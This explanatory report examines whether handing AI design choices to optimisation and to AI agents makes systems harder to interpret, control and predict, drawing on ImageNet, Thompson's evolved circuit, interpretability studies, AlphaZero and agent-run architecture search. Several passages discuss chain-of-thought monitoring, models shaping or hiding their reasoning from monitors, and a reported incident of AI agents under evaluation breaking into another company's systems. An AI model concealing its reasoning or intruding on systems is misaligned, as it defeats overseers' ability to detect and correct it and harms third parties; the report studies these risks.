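# Loss of Interpretability and Control as AI Systems Move Away from Human Design

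## What does it mean for an AI system to move away from human design?

An AI system moves away from human design when choices about it shift from people to optimisation or to other AI systems. Optimisation here means any automatic procedure that adjusts a system to score better on some measure. Engineers once specified most of what went into a program that recognised objects in photographs. They now specify much less, and they no longer specify the part that used to be easiest to explain. Researchers disagree about whether this shift makes AI systems harder to understand, control and predict, or simply more capable.

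### How a modern model works

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum on, usually after replacing a negative sum with zero. Leaving out a constant term, such a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ outputs max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ). Once training ends, the weights stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the units compute for a particular input, so they differ from input to input. The architecture is the fixed plan of which computations the network performs, in what order, and what passes between them.

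A neural network's weights are learned during training rather than set by hand. They usually start as random values. An objective measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and a learning rule, nearly always some form of gradient descent, makes a small change to each weight to reduce the error. After millions of examples, the units respond to useful patterns, which researchers call features. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the standard account for images, in which early layers detect edges and basic shapes and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

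Most leading language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a list of activations for each one. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

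Developers train these models in stages. Pretraining produces a base model by training the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result.

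Since about 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to write out their working, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. This helps because a standard transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it needs somewhere to store the intermediate results of a long calculation, and it can write them in the CoT. Overseers can also read this text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommended that developers monitor it for intent to misbehave, and warned that the opportunity to do so may be fragile.

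### How image features left human hands

In the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest that began in 2010, one design choice passed from people to AI systems while nearly everything else stayed the same. Entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could name up to five categories for each test photograph, and the organisers counted an error if none matched the label.

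According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, the 2010 winner had an error rate of 28.2% and used two hand-made recipes, SIFT and LBP, to describe patches of an image. SIFT divides a patch into blocks and records how strongly edges run in each direction within each block. A person chose that recipe and can say what each number it produces means. Learning from data came later, mainly in a classifier that weighed the descriptions.

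Two years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network with 60 million parameters. They trained it on raw red, green and blue pixel values and did not program it to detect edges. The network, now usually called AlexNet, had an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.2% for a runner-up that used older methods. The vast majority of entries in 2013 were similar networks. By 2015 the winning error rate was 3.57%, below the roughly 5% that *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives for a trained human.

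Only the features came from optimisation. People still chose the photographs, the categories, the scoring rule and the learning rule. They also designed the architecture, which began with five layers of small filters that slide across the picture. For a related contest on locating objects, the organisers built by hand the tree of questions they asked crowd workers, such as "is there an animal in the image?", and found this surprisingly slow.

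Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, wrote that researchers understood much less about learned features than about hand-designed ones such as SIFT. They tested whether single filters each stood for one kind of object by measuring how well each of the 256 filters in the network's fifth layer, on its own, picked out one class of object from the rest. A few did this well. For most classes, though, the information was spread over several filters that had to respond together, so labelling the filters one at a time would not explain the network.

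The loss was uneven, and people recovered some of what they had lost. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that AlexNet's lowest layer learned filters resembling some of the traditional hand-made ones. Optimisation now determined the features, but within a year people were studying those features to make better choices about the parts they still designed. The team that won in 2013 chose its architectures with the help of a new technique for visualising what a network had learned.

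### Who makes each choice now

Features are one of seven choices that together determine most of what an AI system is. The table shows who or what usually makes each choice in leading systems, so it leaves out many exceptions.

| Choice | About 2010 | About 2020 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | People | Optimisation | Optimisation |
| Architecture | People | People, apart from some image models found by automated search | Mostly people, with AI agents proposing variants |
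| Objective | People | People | People set the aim; human ratings, automatic checks and other models do the scoring |
| Data | People collected and labelled it | People wrote it; software filtered it in bulk | People wrote most of it; models write a growing share |
| Learning rule | People | People | People |
| Reasoning format | No written reasoning | Little written reasoning | Mostly human language, with some reasoning moving out of the text |
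| Research process | People | People, with software tuning some settings | People and AI systems together |

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) saw a repeating pattern in this history. Researchers first try to program a whole system by hand. When that proves too hard, they hand-code some components and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. Once they have enough data and computing power, they let the algorithm learn the entire system, which often performs better. Clune expected architectures and learning algorithms to follow the same pattern, and he had some evidence, since an automated search had just produced the best-performing design on ImageNet.

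The forecast has held up unevenly. Most leading general-purpose models still use the transformer, which people designed in 2017. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to devise methods for six machine-learning tasks. Of the resulting methods, 96.8% fell within design spaces that the researchers had derived from human work, and nearly half matched an existing human design exactly. Each agent had at most 24 hours per task on a single older chip, far less than a leading laboratory could use, so the result is better evidence of what agents do by default than of the limits of what they can do.

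Training data has moved further from human design. The 2010 contest used photographs that people had labelled. Language models around 2020 were trained mostly on text that people had written for other reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a shift in the later stages of training towards synthetic data, which algorithms or simulations produce.

Unlike the other features, reasoning format became easier for people to follow before it began to move away from them. Image classifiers in 2012 produced no written reasoning, and language models in 2020 mostly gave answers without it. Later models wrote out a chain of thought, which helped overseers. In September 2026, however, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported safety researchers' view that OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text.

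The research process is a recent addition to the list. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, notes that developers are using AI systems to speed up AI research and development. This choice affects the other six, because an AI system that runs experiments and selects the best results helps determine the architecture, the data and the objective.

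People often hand design decisions over to optimisation deliberately. When the Toronto team chose an architecture, they gave up choosing features. Similarly, an engineer who adopts a design with latent reasoning (multi-step reasoning carried in activations instead of text) chooses the architecture but leaves the format of the reasoning to optimisation. The question of who designed a system therefore has to be asked about each choice separately, because a single answer for the whole system is misleading.

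### Interpretability, control and predictability

Discussions of this shift tend to conflate the loss of interpretability, control and predictability. Interpretability is how far people can explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Control is people's ability to set what a system does, notice when it does something else, and correct it. Predictability is people's ability to say beforehand what it will do.

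Suppose a wildlife charity uses cameras that identify the birds they photograph. If the cameras run a network like AlexNet, nobody at the charity can explain why it labelled a grey smudge a heron, so the network is not interpretable to them. The staff still have control, because they can retrain the network or switch it off. They can also predict fairly accurately how often it will be wrong on similar photographs by testing it on a thousand new ones.

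Now suppose the cameras use a short set of hand-written rules, burned into chips that nobody can update or turn off remotely, and are on an island that nobody can reach until spring. The engineers can explain every mistake and list in advance which species the cameras will confuse, but they lack control because they can't fix the mistakes or turn the cameras off until spring.

Or suppose the rules are just as short, but a program rewrites them each night based on whatever photographs the public has uploaded. Staff can read the new rules every morning and restore the previous day's if they dislike them, but they can't predict in June what the cameras will label as a heron in August.

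In more capable systems, the three depend on each other. The charity can predict its system's behaviour without explaining it because tomorrow's birds look like today's. A general-purpose agent encounters situations that no test covered, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there is substantial uncertainty even about which new capabilities will emerge. Past behaviour is then a weaker guide to what the agent will do, so an explanation of its inner workings is more useful.

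Control also depends on monitorability, which AISI defines as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Monitorability requires less than interpretability does, since a supervisor can catch an agent deleting the wrong files without understanding its weights.

People may detect that an AI system is misbehaving and still be unable to stop it. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations set up, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Panel was assessing an incident from that summer, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts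 AI models. People halted those agents, but the Panel warned that this gives no assurance that they could halt more capable ones.

CoT controllability is a model's ability to shape its written reasoning on instruction, not humans' ability to control the model. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, measured it with more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain keyword. Thirteen models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. These low scores are encouraging because a model that cannot reshape its reasoning when asked may also be unable to disguise it from a monitor. A high score points to weaker human control. Newer models are better at controlling their reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are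 becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so the March figures no longer describe frontier models.

### The thesis and its main rival

This report tests the thesis that shifting choices about AI systems from people to optimisation and to other AI systems makes those systems harder to interpret, control and predict. The intuition is that when a person makes a design choice, someone can usually state the reason for it and find a place to step in and choose differently. A choice made by optimisation comes with a score, but not necessarily with a reason or a place to intervene.

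Versions of this idea predate current models. Clune favoured automating the design of AI, but thought it would probably produce "a complex machine whose inner workings we do not understand". The 2021 forum post *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* ("DL" is deep learning) started from the same history of image features. It predicted that within the decade architectures and learning rules would also be learned rather than designed by hand, and concluded that interpretability would fail. In the comments, its author called this something of a worst case. A commenter argued nearly the opposite, that self-organising systems may divide into specialised parts, as brains do, and be easier to interpret than a network that sends all its computation through one channel.

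The main rival explanation for the loss of interpretability and control is greater capability. A more capable model can work out more without writing anything down, and can follow awkward instructions about its reasoning text more exactly. Neither ability depends on who designed the model. If capability explains all of the loss, an equally capable system would be just as hard to oversee even if people had a reason for every design choice, and keeping people in charge of design would not improve safety.

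Some of the best evidence so far supports both the capability explanation and the thesis. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models which predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, which fits the capability explanation. It also found that some architectural changes improve this kind of reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can raise chain-of-thought controllability. Those findings fit the thesis better, at least where the change handed over a decision that people used to make.

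Separating the effect of design from that of capability would require comparing equally capable systems that differ in who made the design choices, or following one unchanged design as its capability rises. Such comparisons are seldom possible because developers change designs to gain capability. In the ImageNet contest, for example, AlexNet was both harder to explain and far more accurate than the 2010 winner. No entry built on hand-designed features came close to the accuracy of later networks, so nobody could check whether an equally accurate hand-designed system would have been easier to interpret.

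## Why would designs found by search be harder to understand?

One argument is that search keeps whatever scores well, and a design doesn't score better for being readable. Search here includes gradient descent as well as trial and error modelled on evolution. If this argument is right, whether people or search designed a system affects how easy it is to understand, even when the system is weak. Another argument is that once a system outperforms people, it may rely on concepts they don't have. That difficulty would come from the system's capability, however it was designed.

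### Flint's argument

Alex Flint set out the search argument in his 2020 essay *Search versus design*. He uses "design" to mean the way people build sheds and web apps, learning what their materials do and putting things together bit by bit. "Search" means writing an objective function to score candidates, then having a computer try a great many and keep the best.

Flint describes design as alternating between construction and factorization. In construction, an engineer joins existing materials until something works. In factorization, she rearranges the result into parts and gives each part a simple, accurate story about what it does. Flint calls a part and its story an abstraction layer. For example, a programmer who uses the database software Postgres can think about rows and tables without needing to know where the bits are stored in the computer's memory.

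Flint defines a comprehensible artifact as an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artifacts, with only a limited amount of "glue" between them. A car meets this definition because the driver has a simple explanation of the car, the mechanic has one of the engine, and the engine's maker has one of each component. A tree doesn't meet it, since biologists have studied trees for centuries and still don't fully understand them. A neural network that tells dogs from cats is simple to describe from the outside (a picture goes in, a label comes out), but Flint pointed out that nobody knew how to divide the inside into distinct parts that could each be explained simply.

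He argues that search builds things without factorization, that is, without dividing them into parts. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights, each meant to improve the score. Nothing in this process rewards a division into parts, and the process works just as well without one. Human engineers have to factorize because otherwise they lose track of what they have made.

The conclusion depends on a counting argument. Of all possible valid Python programs, nearly all would be spaghetti code, and very few would pass review at a software company. Flint supposes that networks are similar, with only a tiny fraction of the possible weight settings being well organised. Even if training began among those settings, each step would very probably lead away from them unless something kept it there. A process that ignores comprehensibility should therefore produce incomprehensible things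 by default.

This matters to Flint because it affects how far we can trust a design. Suppose a network correctly sorts every list of whole numbers you give it. Testing alone gives you little reason to trust it on a list much longer than any you tried. With a written sorting algorithm, you can check why it works. Flint notes that when the US aviation regulator approves a new aircraft, it relies on the manufacturer's description of how each subsystem works as well as on tests.

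The weak point in this argument is that it counts readable programs as a share of all possible programs. The relevant share is among programs that score well and that training can reach, which could be very different. Nearly all valid Python programs fail to sort a list, yet a successful search for a sorting program returns one that sorts. If an orderly structure helps a network score well, or is easier for gradient descent to find, search will favour it even if nobody specifies it. Flint partly concedes this for biology. Trees and human bodies contain subsystems, and he suggests that natural selection tends to favour separable parts because a genome can store only so much information.

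Flint also addressed evidence that parts of these networks can be understood. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, and his colleagues had traced the connections inside an image network neuron by neuron. They found that curve detectors fed a circle detector, and that a dog-head detector drew on detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that curve detectors had turned up in more or less every vision model his team had looked at. Flint was excited by this work, but noted that years of effort had identified only some elementary pieces of networks that do one fairly simple job, and that a full decomposition was still a long way off. The claim that such networks take great effort to understand is weaker than the claim that they have no understandable structure, and much easier to defend.

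The argument applies whether the designer is a human or a computer. Programmers who construct and never factorize also end up with spaghetti code, and Flint proposed automating design so that computers would produce artifacts and their stories together. When AI systems find network designs, the question would be whether anything in the process makes those systems factorize.

### Thompson's circuit

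Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had already tried a search with almost no human habits built into it, and described the result in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1997). He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock to time the input, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip.

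The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is a grid of simple logic cells that software can rewire by writing to the chip's memory. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell computed and which neighbours it was connected to. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, but one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond. The circuit therefore had to measure times far longer than its cells' delays, which many people thought couldn't be done.

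The search began with 50 random strings. A desktop computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones in random order and scored the output. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from parents that the algorithm picked according to rank, with some mixing of two parents' strings and an average of 2.7 random changes in each. The score was:

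fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of iₜ over the 1 kHz tones) − k₂ × (sum of iₜ over the 10 kHz tones) |

Here iₜ is the output voltage added up over test tone t, and k₁ and k₂ are nearly equal constants that Thompson tuned so that a plain wire from input to output would score zero. The formula rewards a difference in voltage between the two tones. It has no term for modules, tidy wiring or anything else that would make the circuit easier to understand.

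After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,550, it produced waveforms that, in Thompson's words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last visible faults disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks, while Thompson was busy with another project.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values, one after another, and left each that way if the circuit still worked. He ended up with a working core of 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet holding one of them constant badly degraded the circuit. He suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling, effects that digital designers work hard to keep out of their circuits.

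The circuit also depended on conditions that nobody had specified. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved. When Thompson heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb, or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, the output began to flicker. When he loaded the design onto a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same model.

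Later analysis partly explained how the circuit works. Within about 20 nanoseconds of the start of each input pulse, the circuit goes still until the pulse ends. Within 200 nanoseconds after that, the output correctly reflects how long the pulse lasted. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced this behavior. The unconnected cells lie next to, or on, the paths of signals whose timing is critical, and probably alter their delays. The analysts ruled out most explanations for how the circuit measures the pulse, but did not find the right one. They also found that every pulse resets the circuit to a fixed state, which makes a sudden failure after months of working correctly very unlikely. Engineers can rely on that finding even though the timing mechanism remains unexplained.

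Thompson's account of why people don't build circuits like this is close to Flint's. Designers divide a system into parts they can understand, restrict how the parts interact, and then repeat this at a higher level. Thompson's search did none of this. The result had no modules, which didn't surprise him because nothing in the set-up favoured them. The experiment is good evidence that search won't divide a design into understandable parts unless something makes it do so.

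Thompson's circuit is much weaker evidence that designs found by search are hard to understand in general. It is one small circuit, and Thompson deliberately freed it from every constraint he could. Engineers train neural networks within an architecture that people usually chose, and the weights behave almost identically on any suitable processor, so a language model can't come to depend on stray coupling in one particular chip. Thompson also planned to address the circuit's fragility by scoring each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures. That would have selected for robust circuits, but selecting for readable ones would have required a separate term in the score.

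### Olah's curve

Olah liked to illustrate the concepts argument with a graph when he led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, reproduced it in his 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. The graph shows interpretability falling, rising and then falling again as models get stronger.

Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to read because each coefficient shows how much one input counts. Somewhat stronger models are hard to interpret. Olah theorized that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, and so rely on confused approximations. As models get stronger still, the concepts become crisp and familiar. He gave the example of InceptionV1, a 2014 network also known as GoogLeNet, which was easier to interpret than AlexNet. He expected the improvement to continue until roughly human-level performance, after which the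 concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

This was a conjecture, and Hubinger presented it as his own interpretation of Olah's views. Olah called it "a pretty accurate description" in the comments on Hubinger's post. A reader asked him where AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, would fall on the graph. Olah said he could only speculate wildly, but that it must have abstractions that human players lack. He hoped that people could understand them with effort, and he expected the final downward slope to consist of useful ideas that take more and more work to absorb. On that reading, "alien" means hard but not impossible to learn. Hubinger thought the final drop might disappear if the overseer were more capable than an unaided person.

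Daniel Filan, in a later review under the same post, thought the evidence for the rising part of the curve was thin. Image classifiers appeared to use concepts close to human ones, but it was hard to reason about those concepts with confidence without knowing how the networks constructed them. If software searches freely enough for the image that most activates a given neuron, the result looks like nothing recognizable. Filan also argued that a system can use concepts that are easy to understand but hard to find. People easily understand each other's concepts, for example, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring of the brain. As far as he knew, nobody had yet learned anything new about Go by looking inside a Go program.

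### Can people tell what a unit responds to?

Researchers can test the rising part of Olah's curve, at least for image networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel made the first large attempt in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They sampled 767 units from nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Online workers saw one set of images that strongly activated a unit and another set that barely activated it, then had to say which of two new images would activate the unit more. Random guessing would be right half the time.

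The study collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed its quality checks. When the examples were real photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. This test was relatively easy because the new images came from the extremes of what the unit responds to. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it on two of the networks with slightly less extreme images, accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell almost to chance when computer-generated examples replaced the photographs.

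This seems to contradict Olah's expectation that stronger models would be clearer. But the best ImageNet entries had passed the usual estimate of human accuracy by 2015, so a defender of the curve could place the newer networks on its final decline, or say that the rise ended with GoogLeNet. Until someone says how to place a given model on the horizontal axis, the conjecture isn't much use for prediction, because it fits whether stronger models turn out clearer or less clear.

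Nine networks are also too few to reveal a modest trend. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the workers with software that judges how similar two images look. Across the units in the earlier study, its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human ones, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. The software also predicted which untested units new participants would find easiest and hardest. Zimmermann and colleagues then used it to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. GoogLeNet scored highest for interpretability. Models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of between −0.5 and −0.6.

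They also followed a single network, a ResNet-50, through 100 passes over its training data. Its interpretability score rose sharply during the first pass, to around 0.93, and then declined as its accuracy rose. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for features like colour, which can help identify a fish because blue makes one more likely, and later replaces them with complex detectors that people find harder to understand.

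This comes close to following one unchanged design as its capability rises, which would help to separate the search argument from the concepts argument. But later in training the network has both become more capable and gone through more search, so either argument could explain the decline. The early rise in interpretability is more informative. Flint's counting argument suggests that search which ignores legibility shouldn't find legible designs, yet the first pass of training made units much easier to interpret, although training wasn't designed to do that.

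Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that participants can answer the two-choice test correctly without knowing what a unit responds to. If the weakly activating images all show corn, for example, a participant can simply reject the photograph of corn. To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating examples with moderately activating ones that carried almost no information. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. When they measured accuracy relative to these baselines, the network that had looked harder to interpret came out ahead. The 2024 software imitates the same two-choice task, so its rankings may have the same problem.

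Colin and colleagues designed tests that participants could not pass by ruling out wrong answers. They first used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a larger set of features, with only a few active at once, in the hope that each feature will have a single meaning. Participants then saw examples of a feature and either clicked where they thought it would appear in a new image or described it in their own words. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people on six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, general-purpose networks trained on very broad data, in this case without a fixed list of human categories.

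All four foundation models did worse on the clicking test than the network of the same size trained on labelled data. That network scored 86, while the foundation models scored between 71 and 79.7, where chance is 50. People had chosen the categories that the better-scoring network learned, so the result seems to support the thesis that moving choices away from people reduces interpretability. It isn't conclusive, because the test images came from ImageNet, which may suit a network trained on labels of that kind, and the models also differed in other ways.

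The paper's title refers to another result, that interpretability did not correlate significantly with performance on any of three visual tasks. With only six models, however, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant. The correlations for classifying images and dividing them into regions were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, which is quite compatible with the moderate decline across 835 models. Those for grouping the parts of an object were close to zero. The study shows that a vision model's capability doesn't determine how interpretable it is, but it can't show that the two are unrelated.

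Locality, or how much a feature's activity concentrates in one small part of an image, did predict interpretability, with a correlation of 0.91 with clicking scores. People can work out what a feature is about if it responds to a wheel, but find it much harder if it responds faintly to half the street. They also judged their own understanding poorly. They were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 came last of the six models in the clicking test.

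### AlphaZero's chess concepts

AlphaZero is a better test of the concepts argument than these image networks, none of which is superhuman in a way that obviously requires new ideas. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and it plays better than any person. If strong systems found by search use concepts alien to humans, its network should contain many of them.

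*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2021) looked for human chess concepts inside the network, mainly by probing. To probe for a concept, such as how safe a player's king is, researchers score many positions for that concept and then check whether a simple formula can recover the scores from the network's activations. The scores for many human concepts could be recovered accurately, although nothing in AlphaZero's objective rewarded human-like play or activations. The study also found that, during training, the network's knowledge of openings developed rapidly at about the time many of the human concepts became detectable.

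A successful probe shows that information is easy to recover from the activations, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. Because the researchers supplied the list of concepts, a probe also can't measure how much of the network lies outside that list. The paper ends with the question of whether people could go beyond finding human knowledge in the system and learn something new from it.

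Schut and colleagues studied that question in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They first compared AlphaZero's games with human games using spectral analysis, which identifies the main patterns in a set of data, and found features in AlphaZero's games that human games lacked. They then searched the network for new concepts without specifying any in advance. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations that involves only a few units, and they used versions of AlphaZero from different points in its training to select complex positions. For each concept, they collected positions that illustrate it well, called prototypes.

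Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied the prototypes. The paper concludes that people can understand and apply at least some of the knowledge encoded in AlphaZero that humans lack. This is the kind of discovery that Filan had found missing in Go, and it fits Olah's hope that the downward slope reflects the increasing effort needed to understand models.

The method could find only concepts of that simple form, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* acknowledges that others may take more complicated shapes. The search therefore probably favoured concepts that people can learn. The students were also about as capable as any could be, and people have analysed chess for centuries and can test an idea by playing it out. Most uses of AI lack comparable advantages, and experts disagree about how far non-human concepts will be a problem in more general systems. Still, the chess work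 shows that we can't assume a system will be unreadable to people just because it is superhuman and was trained without human input.

### Which step holds up

There is good evidence that search does not optimize for legibility. This can largely be checked by reading the objective. Thompson's score is computed from voltages and an image classifier's from wrong labels, and neither includes a term for legibility. In studies of image networks, legibility also did not improve with performance, and if anything it declined a little.

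The further claim that designs found by search are generally illegible is not well supported. Flint's own essay discusses a reason to doubt it, from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. She argues that a finite set of data can never single out one best model, so many different models will perform almost equally well, and that such a large collection probably includes one that people can understand. If she is right, search often passes over a readable solution that would have scored about as well as the one it kept. Flint admired the argument but disagreed with Rudin's standard, which requires models simple enough to understand on sight. Nobody can understand a 3D printer that way, but people can understand one with the help of a good manual. He wanted complex models for which someone could write an accurate manual, and expected that the manual and the model would have to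 be developed together.

Changing the objective may help. DINOv3, one of the four foundation models that Colin and colleagues tested, was among the most capable models in their study, and its training explicitly encourages local features. It scored 79.6 in the clicking test, against 71 for its predecessor, DINOv2. The two models also differ in other respects, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the change in objective, and DINOv3 still scored lower than the network that had learned from labelled images.

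The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of Flint's conclusion. Engineers can normally explain the parts of a design because they needed that explanation to build it. When search finds a design, it provides a score but no explanation, so people have to work one out afterwards. They have done this for curve detectors and some chess concepts, but not for the timing mechanism in a 32-cell circuit.

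## How much AI architecture is now designed by AI?

AI systems have produced well over two thousand neural-network architectures, nearly all of them small and based mostly on ideas from papers by humans. Automated architecture search predates today's language models, but it can now change much more of a design.

### From a list of parts to free-form code

In neural architecture search, which became popular around 2017, people listed the available parts, such as image filters of several sizes, and set rules for joining them. An algorithm then looked for the combination that scored best. Some algorithms mutated good designs, much as Thompson's did with circuits. Others trained a separate network to propose designs, or used gradient descent to adjust the mix of parts. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) note in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* that in all these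 methods, people fixed the space of possible designs in advance. The search could find an arrangement nobody had considered, but only one made of parts people already knew.

Language models loosened this limit because they can write programs. An agent built on a language model can read the code for a layer, rewrite it and run the result. A candidate can be almost any code that fits into the surrounding program and trains without crashing.

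### How ASI-ARCH searches

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu et al., 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a group of agents that designs layers for language models, and applies it to linear attention. In a standard transformer, attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention instead updates a fixed-size memory at each token, so the computation only doubles. The search started from DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers.

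In each round, an agent reads summaries of one design from the ten best so far and four from the next forty. It also reads the three most relevant notes from a library of about 150, which the researchers distilled from roughly 100 papers. The agent then writes the code for a new layer and explains the reason for the change. Automatic checks reject proposals that repeat an earlier idea or let the model see the words it is supposed to predict.

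The system trains a model of 20 million parameters with the new layer on a billion tokens. If the run crashes, a debugging agent reads the error log and repairs the code. The finished model receives a score:

fitness = (1/3) × [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement in test results) + judge's rating]

Loss is the model's error in predicting the next token. Both improvements are relative to DeltaNet, and σ maps each to a value between 0 and 1 so that neither can dominate. The judge is a language model that rates the design's novelty, efficiency, complexity and elegance. Unlike Thompson's score, this one gives some weight to qualities that could help a human reader, although the elegance rating comes from a model.

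Another agent reads the full record of the run, compares the design with its closest relatives and notes what seems to have helped or hurt. The results and analysis go into a shared store, which later proposals draw on.

ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 of these experiments, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet on both the measurements and the judge's rating. The researchers retrained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, and 105 of those outscored both DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed refinement of it. They then trained five designs at 1.3 billion parameters. The best, FusionGatedFIRNet, averaged 52.01% across 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a strong human design.

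### How much the gain means

These differences are small, and the models have far fewer parameters than leading models, which also train on far more than the 15 billion tokens used here. A design's advantage can disappear as models grow. In the same paper, Gated DeltaNet beat DeltaNet by 0.94 points on seven tests at 340 million parameters but trailed it by 0.88 points on the same tests at 1.3 billion, almost entirely because of one test. That 1.82-point change is larger than the best AI design's lead.

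The comparison also leaves out an ordinary transformer, so it doesn't show whether any of the 105 would be worth using instead.

Trying 1,773 candidates also favours designs that happen to suit the tests used for selection. The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on those tests, but by only 0.29 on six new ones. Xu and colleagues take the gain on the new tests as evidence that the search did not overfit. It suggests that some of the original gain is real, but much of that gain may be specific to the original tests.

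The finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. Linear attention is meant to save computation, so a fairer test would have let DeltaNet use the same resources, for instance by training it on more text.

*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin et al., 2026) used a stronger baseline and larger models, but a narrower search. Its AIRA-Compose agents arranged known building blocks, as in older architecture searches, and the researchers scaled the best results to as many as 3 billion parameters. At 1 billion, the 14 resulting architectures consistently outperformed Llama 3.2, a transformer from Meta, with accuracy gains of 2.4% and 3.8% for two of them. In a companion experiment, agents wrote new attention mechanisms, which came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human designs on two long-text tests but did not beat them. In this study,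 at least, agents had more success arranging human-designed components than writing new ones.

### What other agents were free to change

Other groups set different limits. Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025), in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, built Genesys, whose agents redesign the block of code that a language model repeats from layer to layer. Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026), in *AutoResearch-RL*, had an agent improve a training script. Safdar and Saadeldin gave a single agent about ten weeks to improve an unusual image classifier, and listed every human intervention.

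| Project | What agents could change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| ASI-ARCH | The code of the attention layer | The network's width and number of heads, the data, the training procedure and a ceiling on cost |
| Genesys | The code of the repeated block, or of units within it | The form of the block's input and output, the data and the training procedure |
| AutoResearch-RL | Anything in one training script, including the learning rule's settings | The data, the test and five minutes of training per attempt |
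| Safdar and Saadeldin's agent | Mostly settings at first, then the model's code | The kind of attention, the size limit and the sequence of tasks |

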